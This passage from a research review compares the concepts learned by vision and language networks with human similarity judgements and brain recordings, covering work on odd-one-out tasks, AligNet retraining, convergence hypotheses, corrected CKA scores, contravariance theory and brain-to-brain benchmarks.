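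There are two reasons to interpret the visual bias cautiously. The simulated choices used VGG-16's activations without reweighting them, and Storrs and colleagues found that reweighting a network's features can greatly improve its match with the brain. The comparison may also be a little unfair, because people who compare two pictures can draw on everything they know about the objects. Mahner and colleagues accept that people may rely much more on appearance when they are only recognising an object. Their finding is about how people judge similarity, which is only one use of concepts.

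### What models learn from text

If image networks lack semantic dimensions, models that learn from language might have them. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gave the 4.7 million triplets to two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received only the objects' names and short descriptions, while Gemini Pro Vision received the photographs. The study then derived 66 dimensions from each model's answers.

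| | People | Gemini Pro Vision | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions correlating above 0.4 with a human one | – | 42 of 66 | 31 of 66 |
| Accuracy at sorting objects into 18 categories | 87% | 78% | 83% |
| Dimensions that matter for a typical object | 7–13 | 2–10 | 3–8 |

A correlation of 0.4 is a lenient standard, since it means two dimensions share only 16 per cent of their variance. Still, a model that worked only from words grouped objects into categories nearly as well as people's own judgements did. Mahner and colleagues found roughly the reverse for VGG-16.

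The dimensions missing from the models were mostly about appearance. People had dimensions for white, red and black and for several shapes. ChatGPT-3.5 had none for colour or shape, and Gemini had some for shape and texture but none for specific colours. Both models also made finer semantic distinctions than people did, such as separating vegetables from other food. Du and colleagues point out that people can tell vegetables from nuts, but may put both under "food" when they compare very different objects. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people's ratings of about 4,442 words. Models without sensory experience matched people only on features that don't depend on the senses or on movement.

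Both of the models that Du and colleagues studied are now old, so the specific gaps found in them may not apply to current models. But the researchers also found that a model's answers can look much more human than its internal representations, a difference that could matter in any model. They compared odd-one-out answers with the similarities between internal representations in two other models whose activations were publicly available. In Qwen2-VL, which takes both pictures and text, the two had a correlation of only 0.38. Its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with human similarities, while its internal representations had a correlation of 0.42. In the text-only Llama 3.1, the correlations with human similarities were much closer, at 0.51 for answers and 0.49 for internal representations. The comparison used one simple measure of internal similarity, and a better one might have narrowed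 the gap.

The dimensions from both models also predicted brain activity in the Natural Scenes Dataset. With encoding models, Gemini's dimensions did nearly as well as the human ones, and ChatGPT-3.5's did about 90 per cent as well. With RSA, which did not reweight the dimensions, Gemini's did about 85 per cent as well as the human ones, and ChatGPT-3.5's about 60 per cent.

### Why do captions predict the visual brain?

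Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used language models trained only on text to predict people's brain responses to photographs. They took 906 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset, each with one caption written by a person and five generated by different AI models. Five language models turned each caption into a list of numbers, and the researchers used these lists to predict activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The people in the scanner never saw the captions.

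The best captions predicted activity in these areas almost as well as features from vision networks did. In the RSA comparison, the two performed about equally well, although both accounted for less than half of the explainable variance. Most of the machine-generated captions predicted activity better than the human ones, which were short and less fluent. Longer captions, which described more of what was visible, usually did best.

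Language models tuned to represent the meaning of whole passages gave consistently more accurate predictions than models trained only to predict the next word. In the two best models, the most accurate predictions came from layers just after a stage that other researchers associate with abstract information about grammar and meaning. These results suggest that captions can predict brain responses because they convey what is in the picture, and that a good representation of that meaning captures much of what the later visual areas respond to.

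Captions did even better at matching people's judgements. When the same eight people arranged 100 of the photographs on a screen so that similar ones were close together, the best caption representations matched their arrangements more closely than any vision network did. In a smaller study, *Comparing brain, human, and machine perceptual similarity of visual images* (Chong, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), the similarity structure of 64 language models correlated more with late visual areas (0.27) than with early ones (0.19), while 573 vision models showed no such difference. The study used brain activity predicted by a model, so it is supporting evidence at best.

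The text given to language models already contains human visual categories, so we should not conclude that the models developed these categories independently. A caption such as "a train travels through a rural landscape" comes from a person, or from a model that learned to describe pictures from human text. The picture has therefore been divided into a train and a landscape before the language model receives anything. People use these categories when they write to communicate with each other, and learning them helps a model predict the text well.

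This is good news for anyone overseeing systems that learn mostly from text, because those systems probably have many human categories available. It is weaker evidence about systems that learn mainly from camera footage or other sensor data, which nobody has sorted into categories in advance. A model that has learned our categories may also have learned others, which tests built around human dimensions would tend to miss.

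### Face units and face areas

Another way to look for human categories in a network is to search for units that specialise in them. Neuroscientists find the face area in a person's brain with a standard test that compares responses to faces and to other things. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Murty, 2026) applied such a test to 35 networks. All the trained networks, but none of the untrained ones, had units that responded more strongly to particular categories.

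They then compared these units with nine human brain areas on 515 new photographs, and no network matched a person's brain responses as well as another person's brain did. One person's average response in an area typically had a correlation of 0.71 with another person's, while the networks reached 0.56. For the detailed pattern of activity within an area, the correlations were 0.47 between people and 0.21 for the networks.

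The networks' units made systematic errors, failing to reproduce several patterns found in the human brain. In people, the face area responds about as strongly to animal faces as to human ones, the place area responds less to scenes that contain people, and clothing makes little difference to the body area's response. The selective units were also neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to predict the corresponding brain areas, which means that much of the useful information must be spread across other units.

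If Contier and colleagues are right that a face area responds to a few dimensions and not simply to faces, a network unit could pass the standard test for a "face unit" while responding to quite a different mixture of dimensions. The label fairly describes the pictures the unit prefers, but it doesn't establish that the unit and the brain area respond similarly to other pictures.

### People differ too

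The human dimensions described so far are an average over thousands of people. Hebart and colleagues repeated some triplets to measure how consistent individuals are. The same person gave the same answer about 86 per cent of the time, whereas the ceiling for predicting choices across people is about 68 per cent. The 86 per cent is probably too high, because the repeats came only 16 to 20 triplets later and people may have remembered their answers. But the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people.

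Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, studied such differences in the eight people who had arranged the 100 photographs. They started from DreamSim, a network trained to predict how similar people in general find two images. For each person, they used 80 of the photographs to learn a weight for each of the network's 1,792 features, then tested the result on the other 20. The correlation with a person's own judgements rose for all eight people, from an average of 0.25 to 0.31. The improvement is modest, but random disagreement could not have produced it consistently on new photographs.

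Chong and colleagues found no evidence that people with similar brain responses make similar judgements. Across the 28 pairs of people, the correlation between similarity of brain responses and similarity of judgements was −0.19, which was not statistically significant. With only eight people, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship, and they cite an earlier study by Charest and colleagues that did link individual differences in the brain to differences in perceived similarity.

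The team also retrained models of each person's brain activity to fit that person's judgements. The models' average correlation with the judgements rose from 0.19 to 0.38, but their accuracy at predicting voxel activity fell by about 9 per cent, so fitting the judgements partly conflicted with fitting brain activity, at least in these models.

Asking whether a network shares "the" human ontology is therefore too simple. A network that disagrees with the average person on a third of all triplets may be no more unusual than many individuals. It would be unusual if it disagreed on triplets where nearly everyone agrees, such as the fox, the starfish and the cat.

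### Retraining networks on human judgements

The most direct test of whether the remaining differences can be fixed is to train networks to remove them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this with a method called AligNet, described in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025). According to Lampinen and Greff, the THINGS choices cover too few images to train a large network, which quickly overfits them and forgets much of what it had learned before.

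The researchers worked around this in three steps. First they built a "teacher" from an existing vision model, SigLIP. They left the model unchanged and trained only a linear transformation of its output to predict human choices. They trained it on probabilities instead of single choices, so the teacher also learned where people were unsure. A penalty kept the transformation from disturbing the model's finer distinctions. The teacher agreed with 61.7 per cent of human choices, against a ceiling of 66.7 per cent.

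In the second step, the team used the teacher to generate millions of artificial judgements covering about a million images. They first had it sort the ImageNet photographs into broad clusters, then formed triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher assigned probabilities to the three possible answers.

In the third step, they retrained other networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities. If p is the teacher's probability for each answer and q is the student's, the training reduces the sum over the three answers of

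p × ln(p / q).

This sum is zero when the teacher and student agree completely. If the teacher had the first set of weights in the fox example and the student had the second set, with the exaggerated colour, the sum would be about 0.42. Training would then change the student's representations to bring the fox and the cat relatively closer together. A second penalty discouraged large changes to the student's original weights.

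To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people, on three kinds of triplet. The table shows how often the networks gave the answer most people gave:

| Kind of triplet | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

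The biggest gains were for broad categories, where the weakest network had started barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. In that network, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and retraining moved them towards other animals. The student networks agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. This makes sense because they had learned from pooled judgements, which leave out each person's quirks.

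The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. For broad categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 afterwards. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have since been superseded, did about as well as the better vision networks had before retraining, and clearly worse than the students. In those models at least, adding language did not achieve what training on human judgements did.

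The other tests are more informative than the odd-one-out test, because the networks were trained on odd-one-out judgements. When the networks had to learn new classes from a single example each, retraining helped in 32 of 40 cases. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, and it improved results when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images. These gains suggest that human-like groupings help a network apply a category to new cases, which is closer to shared use than a matching similarity score is.

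The best retrained network was still below the human ceiling on distinctions within a category, and no better than the best original network. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their models do not account for context, although people judge the same objects differently for different purposes, and that human representations may vary between individuals and cultures. The teacher was also a network, so the students would have learned any mistakes it made in extending the judgements from 1,854 images to a million.

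Human similarity judgements also don't always reflect which differences matter. Almost anyone asked to pick the odd one out from a venomous coral snake, a harmless milk snake that looks like it, and a teapot would pick the teapot. Training a network on that choice teaches it to represent the two snakes as similar, but doesn't teach it to distinguish the dangerous one.

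## Do separately trained networks and brains converge on the same concepts?

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained networks on human judgements, which made them group objects more as people do. Nobody can collect such judgements for everything a capable system might know, so it matters how much networks agree with people without this training. Convergence is the tendency of separately trained systems to arrive at similar representations. Researchers disagree about its cause, and the cause affects which future systems we should expect to share our concepts.

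### Three explanations

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed, puts the cause in the world itself. An abstraction here is a summary that drops most of a system's details but keeps whatever helps to predict its effects elsewhere. To predict a planet's orbit, for example, an astronomer can treat the star as a single point with a mass. The hypothesis combines three claims:

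- The world abstracts well, so for most systems such a summary is far smaller than a full description.
- These summaries correspond to the concepts people use, such as "tree".
- A wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth's work makes the idea more precise with "natural latents". A latent is a quantity that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a loaded die. Suppose two people each throw the die a thousand times. Once you know the bias, one person's results don't help you predict the other's. Each person can also estimate the bias from their own results alone. A quantity with both properties, at least approximately, is a natural latent. A theorem shows that agents with different models of the same data can translate natural latents into each other's terms. The theorem doesn't establish whether "diamond" or "tampering" is a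 natural latent, which is an empirical question.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's idea that what we perceive is only the shadow of an underlying reality. A photograph and a caption are both partial views of the same scene, so networks that learned enough from either should end up with the same structure. In Mineault's explanation of the idea's appeal, a dense enough sample of reality is compatible with only one geometry, while networks trained on small samples each have their own blind spots. Brain activity would be another partial view. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) concludes that whatever pushes networks towards the shared structure should also bring them closer to brains.

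*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that it is unclear what the networks are supposed to converge to. Events in the world and their probabilities are not representations, so a representation can't become more like them. Researchers can avoid this by testing only whether networks become more like each other.

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, a more modest proposal from May 2026, is that learners with similar data, designs and goals should arrive at similar concepts, perhaps only while those conditions last. It is based on an analogy with biology. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both need to swim fast. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and look nothing like either. Some pressures to form certain concepts act on almost any learner. Treating an apple as one object with a position and a speed takes far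 less memory than tracking its atoms, so most systems that model the physical world should have something like the concept of an object. Other pressures, such as those from a particular set of senses, vary much more between learners.

| Hypothesis | Source of agreement | What it alone predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction | The structure of the world | One could work out the shared concepts by studying the world, without examining any learner |
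| Platonic representation | Large, varied samples of one reality | The overall geometry of models becomes more alike as they improve, even between images and text |
| Convergent abstraction | Similar data, designs and pressures | Agreement can break down when these change, even if the world and the models' ability stay the same |

The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't require a shared geometry. Natural latents concern the information that a summary contains, so two systems could share all of them and still differ on whether a dog is more like a cat or a wolf. All three hypotheses predict some agreement among networks trained on ordinary photographs, so finding agreement doesn't distinguish between them.

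### Does one geometry emerge as models grow?

Much of the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis comes from comparing how vision networks represent photographs with how language models represent the matching captions. More capable language models had higher similarity scores with the vision networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that raw scores can rise with model size even when the models are no more alike.

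One reason is that CKA scores can be too high when a model has many units relative to the number of images. Another is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 10 layers each allow 100 comparisons, while two with 40 layers each allow 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 100. Larger models usually have both more units and more layers.

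To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that each photograph went with a random caption, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and found the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected version of a raw score s is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose a small pair of models has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, and a large pair has 0.60 and 0.50. Both corrected scores are 0.20, so the apparent gain disappears.

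The real comparison covered 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 images with text. Correction reduced the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for a Procrustes measure from 0.89 to 0.39. For a measure based on near neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. This measure takes the ten pictures closest to each picture in the vision network and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model, then counts how many of those captions belong to those pictures. Chance would give an overlap of about 1 per cent, however large the models were.

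Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are close neighbours, but not on how far apart things are. They see this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because models that shared a whole geometry would also share neighbours. The remaining correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 could still reflect a weak overall trend. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, since one counts shared neighbours and the other compares amounts of similarity. The contrast between "local" and "global" may therefore be only part of the explanation.

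If the conclusion is right, two networks would agree on many small, everyday groups but not on broad ones such as "living thing". Both might place labradors among other dogs and armchairs among other chairs, yet disagree about whether dogs are closer to horses or to furniture. This fits the results of Muttenthaler and colleagues, in which the weakest network did barely better than guessing when the pictures came from broadly different categories.

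Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, also found that small neighbourhoods matter most. Local intrinsic dimension measures how many directions a network's representations vary in around a given image. If the images lie along a line, doubling the distance from one of them takes in twice as many neighbours. On a flat sheet it takes in four times as many, and in m dimensions 2ᵐ times as many. To estimate m, one takes the distance T(K) to the K-th nearest neighbour and the distance T(j) to each closer one, and calculates

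m = 1 / average of ln(T(K) / T(j)).

Networks with a lower local dimension were more similar to the best-performing network, predicted human fMRI responses better and were more accurate on ImageNet. Dimension measured over larger neighbourhoods was less informative. This need not contradict Elmoznino and Bonner, who found better predictions from layers whose activity spreads over more directions overall, because activity can lie on a surface that has few dimensions locally but curves through hundreds.

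These are correlations, and model size and training data may confound them, since the same study found that bigger models and more training data lower the local dimension. Measuring similarity to the most accurate network also makes a link with accuracy likely, because a network that closely resembles a very good classifier will probably classify well.

### Which dimensions recur?

Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for the specific properties that vision networks share, which an overall similarity score doesn't identify. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs and tasks, measuring how reliably each dimension turned up in other networks and how well it matched human fMRI data. The dimensions that networks shared most also matched the brain best. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions hardly changed its representational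 similarity to the brain.

To find out what such dimensions contain, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, gave 162 vision models 22,248 photographs, twelve for each object in THINGS. They broke each model's similarity structure down into 50 dimensions with no negative weights, then matched the dimensions one to one for every pair of models. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its counterparts in the other 161 models, adjusted so that chance agreement is zero. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions differed considerably between models.

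People then looked at the pictures that scored highest on 1,059 of the dimensions and said what, if anything, the pictures had in common. They could find no shared meaning or appearance for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 per cent grouped objects at least partly by what the objects were. Universal dimensions also predicted macaque IT activity better than model-specific ones did, and were slightly better at predicting people's odd-one-out choices (42 per cent correct against 37 per cent, where guessing gives 33 per cent).

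A model's average universality had almost no correlation with its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or its number of parameters (0.08). It also did not differ reliably between convolutional networks and transformers, or between models trained on smaller and larger versions of ImageNet. But the untrained networks scored close to zero, so the shared dimensions come from learning.

The training task did matter in one group of networks with the same design and training images. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and one trained to remove noise from images had the least universal. In another small group, a network trained only on faces scored about half as high as networks trained on varied objects. Several comparisons that found no reliable difference involved only about ten models, so they could have missed real effects.

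These results fit poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that better models should have more in common. Yu and colleagues found that more accurate networks resembled each other more, but they tested whether a linear map could predict one network from another, a looser standard than matching individual dimensions. The effects of task and training images fit the convergent abstraction hypothesis somewhat better. The natural abstraction hypothesis can also explain why networks of so many designs learn the same dimensions, but the evidence does not show that the world alone produces them, because people chose what to photograph and designed most of the tasks. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of models is biased towards tasks people find useful and that their images show everyday objects.

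None of this evidence establishes what a shared dimension represents. A pattern of activity that occurs for both diamonds and good glass copies could mean "diamond", in which case the network is wrong about the copies, or "diamond or good copy", in which case it is right about both. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on how representations vary together can't solve it. Finding the same pattern in more networks would not settle which meaning is correct.

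### A small core and a long tail

Ten dimensions are enough to match the brain, even though a network has thousands of units. Mineault suggests this is because the methods Chen and Bonner used are barely affected by the many low-variance directions, a weakness of RSA and CKA described earlier.

This effect can be strong. In an invented example, two networks share ten directions, each with a variance of 8. Each network also has 1,000 private directions, each with a variance of 0.02 and unrelated to anything in the other network. The shared directions account for 80 per cent of each network's variance and the private ones for 20 per cent. But CKA in effect squares the variances, so the shared directions contribute 10 × 8² = 640 and the private ones only 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4. The score is 640/640.4, or 0.999. By this measure the networks look almost identical, although 99 per cent of each network's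 directions have no counterpart in the other.

The brain also has a long tail of weak dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found that information about natural scenes extends over thousands of dimensions of cortical activity, with variance falling off steadily and no clear cut-off. When the researchers aligned recordings from different people, they found that these dimensions were shared, including the weak ones. So agreement on the strongest few dimensions covers only a small part of what people's brains have in common.

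Networks share some dimensions, but these don't capture everything a network represents. When Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time, the model-specific ones contributed about as much to a model's similarity structure as the universal ones did. A later section covers network dimensions that brains appear to lack.

### Do hard tasks force agreement?

Cao and Yamins (2024) gave another reason to expect convergence, which they call the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so the more alike any two solutions should be. The pixel-reading networks of Dujmović and colleagues had an easy task and solved it in a way that no brain would. That solution doesn't work on ordinary photographs, and a harder task would rule out others.

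*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the principle into theorems. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map converts one layer's activations into the other's, and strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from scale. Weak alignment is usually much easier to achieve. But if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after an activation function, every unit that the task uses must have a matching unit in the other network.

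An activation function that turns negative sums into zero puts a bend in each unit's response. Suppose the units of one network compute x and y, and those of another compute x + y and x − y. Before the activation function, a linear map can convert one pair into the other. After it, the first network's responses bend where x or y is zero, and the second's bend where x + y or x − y is zero. A linear map can't move these bends, so it can no longer convert one layer's responses into the other's.

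If a layer has d units and any network of the same design needs at least m of them to do the task, then at least m/d of the units must match. In a layer of 1,000 units, a hard task that needs 600 guarantees a match for 60 per cent, while an easy one that needs ten guarantees it for only 1 per cent. A second theorem shows that a match in the last layer spreads back through the earlier ones. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, convergence between networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable". Their claim is about two solutions to the same task. They expect a weaker resemblance between solutions to different tasks in the same world, which is the case the Platonic hypothesis covers.

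The theorems assume that the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no unit in a layer is redundant, and that learning doesn't lead them to certain rare exceptions. These assumptions may not hold, and Yamins and Nayebi leave testing them to future work. They speculate that brains are minimal because this saves energy. Even if both assumptions hold, the theorems don't guarantee a high RSA score, because one network may have many copies of a unit that the other has only once, which changes the distances between its patterns.

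*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) raises a different objection, which is that a task's solutions can be few and still differ greatly from one another. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), for example, networks trained to produce the same rhythms developed different internal structures depending on their starting weights. That task may not have been hard enough for the principle to apply. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which harder tasks made the activity of recurrent networks more alike, even as their weights became more different.

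The evidence from brains is less favourable. As an earlier section described, networks' match to the brain levels off as they get better at recognising objects, and in some datasets it falls. It should keep improving if harder tasks forced networks towards the brain's solution. Mehta and Bonner also found that networks trained to sort pictures into eight broad groups matched the brain as well as networks trained on 1,000 classes. These results may arise because naming the objects in photographs isn't the task that shaped the brain. But that explanation limits what the principle can predict, because nobody yet has a good measure of how hard the brain's tasks are or how closely a network's tasks resemble them.

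### Similar content, different learning

Two systems could also reach similar representations while learning differently. Networks learn by backpropagation. After a network processes an image, the algorithm measures the error in the output, then works backwards layer by layer to calculate gradients, which describe how changing each weight would alter the error. Neuroscientists have long debated whether brains do something equivalent.

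In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) used fMRI and recordings of the brain's magnetic fields to test whether the brain uses a form of backpropagation. If it does, some brain activity should carry signals like a network's gradients. These signals should appear after the initial response to the image and travel from late visual areas back to early ones. The team, mostly at Meta, fitted one set of encoding models to predict brain activity from DINOv3's activations and another to predict it from the network's gradients.

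The activations followed the familiar order, with later layers matching later areas and later responses. The gradients also predicted brain activity, including some that the activations did not explain, mainly in late visual cortex and from half a second after the image appeared. But the gradients were in the wrong order. In the magnetic recordings, the gradients from all layers matched best at the same moment as the last layer's activations, with no delay and no sign of a signal moving backwards. In the fMRI data, gradients from late layers tended to match early visual areas best, roughly the reverse of the pattern for activations.

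Raugel and colleagues conclude that networks and brains may share similar content but probably learn it by fundamentally different mechanisms. The evidence for similar content is much stronger than the evidence for different mechanisms. The gradients reflect DINOv3's errors, and a person looking at the same photograph might make different errors or have nothing to learn from it. Neither recording method can detect changes at individual synapses, where learning takes place.

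If the conclusion is right, it counts against the idea that networks resemble brains because they learn by the same rule. The resemblance would have to come from something else they share, such as the images or the task. All three hypotheses allow for that. The result mainly shows that learners can converge despite one large difference between them, which makes the narrowest versions of the convergent abstraction hypothesis less likely.

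### What neuroscientists make of convergence

On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published an exchange between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they debate whether accurate predictions of brain activity from an AI model can lead to an understanding of the brain's workings, and whether reaching that understanding also means modelling the body. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among the organisations that released or began building large models of human or mouse brains in 2026, hoping that more brain data will keep improving them.

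Mineault argues that the Platonic hypothesis makes convergence the default, so the most interesting cases to study are those where capable networks and brains differ. If the hypothesis were exactly true, neuroscientists could wait for AI models to improve until they matched the brain. Because the match has stopped improving, he thinks the remaining differences can reveal what is particular to brains, such as their architectural constraints. An overseer also has reason to study these differences, since an average similarity score gives little information about which concepts a network and a person disagree on.

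Lacking a body may also affect which concepts a network learns. A network trained only on photographs can learn what handles look like and that they tend to appear on cups and doors. But it has no hands, so nothing in its training directly rewards it for distinguishing a handle that a person could grip from one that is too small or too hot. If agreement depends on shared pressures, as the convergent abstraction hypothesis holds, then networks and people are likely to differ on concepts such as "graspable". Most of the experiments described here would not detect such a difference, because they tested how systems represent pictures of objects and never required them to pick anything up.

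## Does the match hold under stricter comparisons?

To judge whether a network's score is high, it helps to know what score a brain would get. People's brains differ, so even another person's brain would not match yours perfectly. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that a network should resemble a brain as closely as one brain resembles another. The test is named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's, but it covers internal activity as well as behaviour.

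### How alike are two brains?

The experimenter picks a measure, such as RSA or linear prediction, and calculates it for every pair of brains in the dataset, then for the network paired with each brain. The network passes if a statistical test detects no difference between the two sets of scores and the network's scores are not systematically worse. A network can pass with one measure and fail with another.

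Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence of a match when there are few brains to compare. Many macaque experiments use two animals, which make only one pair, so a statistical test would have little chance of detecting that a network matches poorly. Feather and colleagues also acknowledge that sparse recordings make the test too lenient. If the electrodes pick up only a few neurons, two brains will appear to match badly, which lowers the score the network has to reach.

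Feather and colleagues estimate that the best networks already reach about 90 per cent of the brain-to-brain level on a widely used set of macaque IT recordings and on human fMRI responses to natural images. Networks fall much further short in the macaque's frontal cortex and in human hearing. They conclude that research on object vision needs new datasets more than slightly higher scores on the old ones.

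There are two ways to calculate the brain-to-brain level. The pairwise method compares individuals with each other. The averaged method compares one person's brain with the average of everyone else's.

Suppose ten people view the same images. In each person, a voxel's response is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a private part that comes from noise and individual differences, each with a variance of 1. The responses of any two people then have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging nine people's responses reduces the private variance to 1/9, so the average has a correlation of 1/√(1.11 × 2), or 0.67, with the tenth person's responses. If a network's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the shared part, their correlation with each person's responses is 0.8/√2, or 0.57. The network's predictions therefore match a person's responses better than another individual's responses do, but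 less well than the average of nine others does.

The network scores above the pairwise level because its predictions don't include any one person's idiosyncrasies. Feather and colleagues recommend correcting both scores for noise, which removes some of this advantage, but a network that resembles an average brain can still match each person better than other people do. This isn't a flaw when the question is about shared concepts, since a shared concept is by definition not specific to one person. However, a network can pass the pairwise test and still miss much of what people have in common.

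Höfling and colleagues calculated both levels for the ten people in their video study. Each person watched 1,000 three-second clips three times and another 102 test clips ten times. Of the 47 networks, 26 were copies of one design, each trained on a different task with the same four million indoor scenes. The others included image classifiers, CLIP and several video models. V-JEPA 2, a family of networks that learn from unlabelled video by filling in hidden parts, scored highest overall.

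With linear prediction, the best networks reached or passed the pairwise level in almost all of the 19 visual areas tested. With RSA they did not. The table gives the scores of one V-JEPA 2 network as a fraction of the pairwise level, so 1 means that the network did as well as another person's brain:

| Area | Linear prediction | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| V4 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| V8 | 1.17 | 0.56 |
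| Rear of IT | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Fusiform face complex | 0.77 | 0.30 |

A CLIP network did better in the last two areas, scoring 1.11 and 1.02 on linear prediction. Linear prediction favours networks partly because their activations lack the noise found in another person's voxel readings. It also reweights the network's features, which RSA did not do here, so the results fit Storrs and colleagues' suggestion that networks have many of the brain's features in the wrong proportions.

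Passing can also mean little. In V8, a small area of the ventral stream, the V-JEPA 2 network predicted responses better than another person's brain did, but it explained less than a quarter of the variance. Höfling and colleagues doubt that differences between such scores mean much when so much variance remains unexplained. They found the averaged level substantially higher than the pairwise one and suggest that it may be a better target.

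### Predicting the network from the brain

Researchers usually fit linear maps in only one direction, to predict brain activity from network activity. Two brains, however, should predict each other about equally well. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, therefore argue that researchers should treat a network like another animal, using the strictest kind of map that still works between real brains and fitting it in both directions.

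The strictest map, which pairs individual units with individual neurons, is too strict. When Thobani and colleagues tried a version of it on the Natural Scenes Dataset, it predicted one person's brain responses poorly from another's. Ridge regression, which is linear, did best. So the usual linear map is not unreasonably flexible for fMRI data, but using it only to predict the brain from the network doesn't test how well the brain predicts the network.

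In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) reversed the comparison by predicting each network unit's activations from the responses of neurons in macaque IT. The reverse score is the share of the units' variance that the neurons explain. The network in the earlier example, which recognises animals by their fur but weakly encodes roundness, could have a nearly perfect forward score for a neuron that responds to rounded outlines. Its reverse score would be low, because that neuron can't predict the activations of the units that respond to fur.

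The researchers used 1,320 natural or realistic synthetic images, according to *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), a York University statement that accompanied the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. Each image showed a dog, zebra, bird, bear, elephant, face, chair, plane, apple or car against an indoor or outdoor background. Another 300 images showed the same ten objects in other styles, such as outlines, drawings and artistic variations. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), a conference abstract, reports recordings from 288 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques, which learned to tell the ten objects apart in all 45 possible pairs.

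Networks with good forward scores explained about 50 per cent of the variance in the neurons' responses, but many of their units could not be predicted from the neurons. The gap between forward and reverse scores varies by network. In a separate study of other macaque recordings, discussed below, one network's reverse score was just 12 per cent.

When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from the other's, the scores were about the same in both directions. This control shows that the method doesn't produce a gap between directions just because two systems differ. They conclude that the networks represent things that IT does not.

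They also found that reverse scores depend on how many dimensions a network's features have, what the network learned to do and how well it resists adversarial attacks. An adversarial attack changes the network's answer by altering an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Adversarial training adds such images, with the correct labels, to the training set. This should raise the reverse score, because it discourages the network from relying on faint pixel patterns that probably mean nothing to a monkey.

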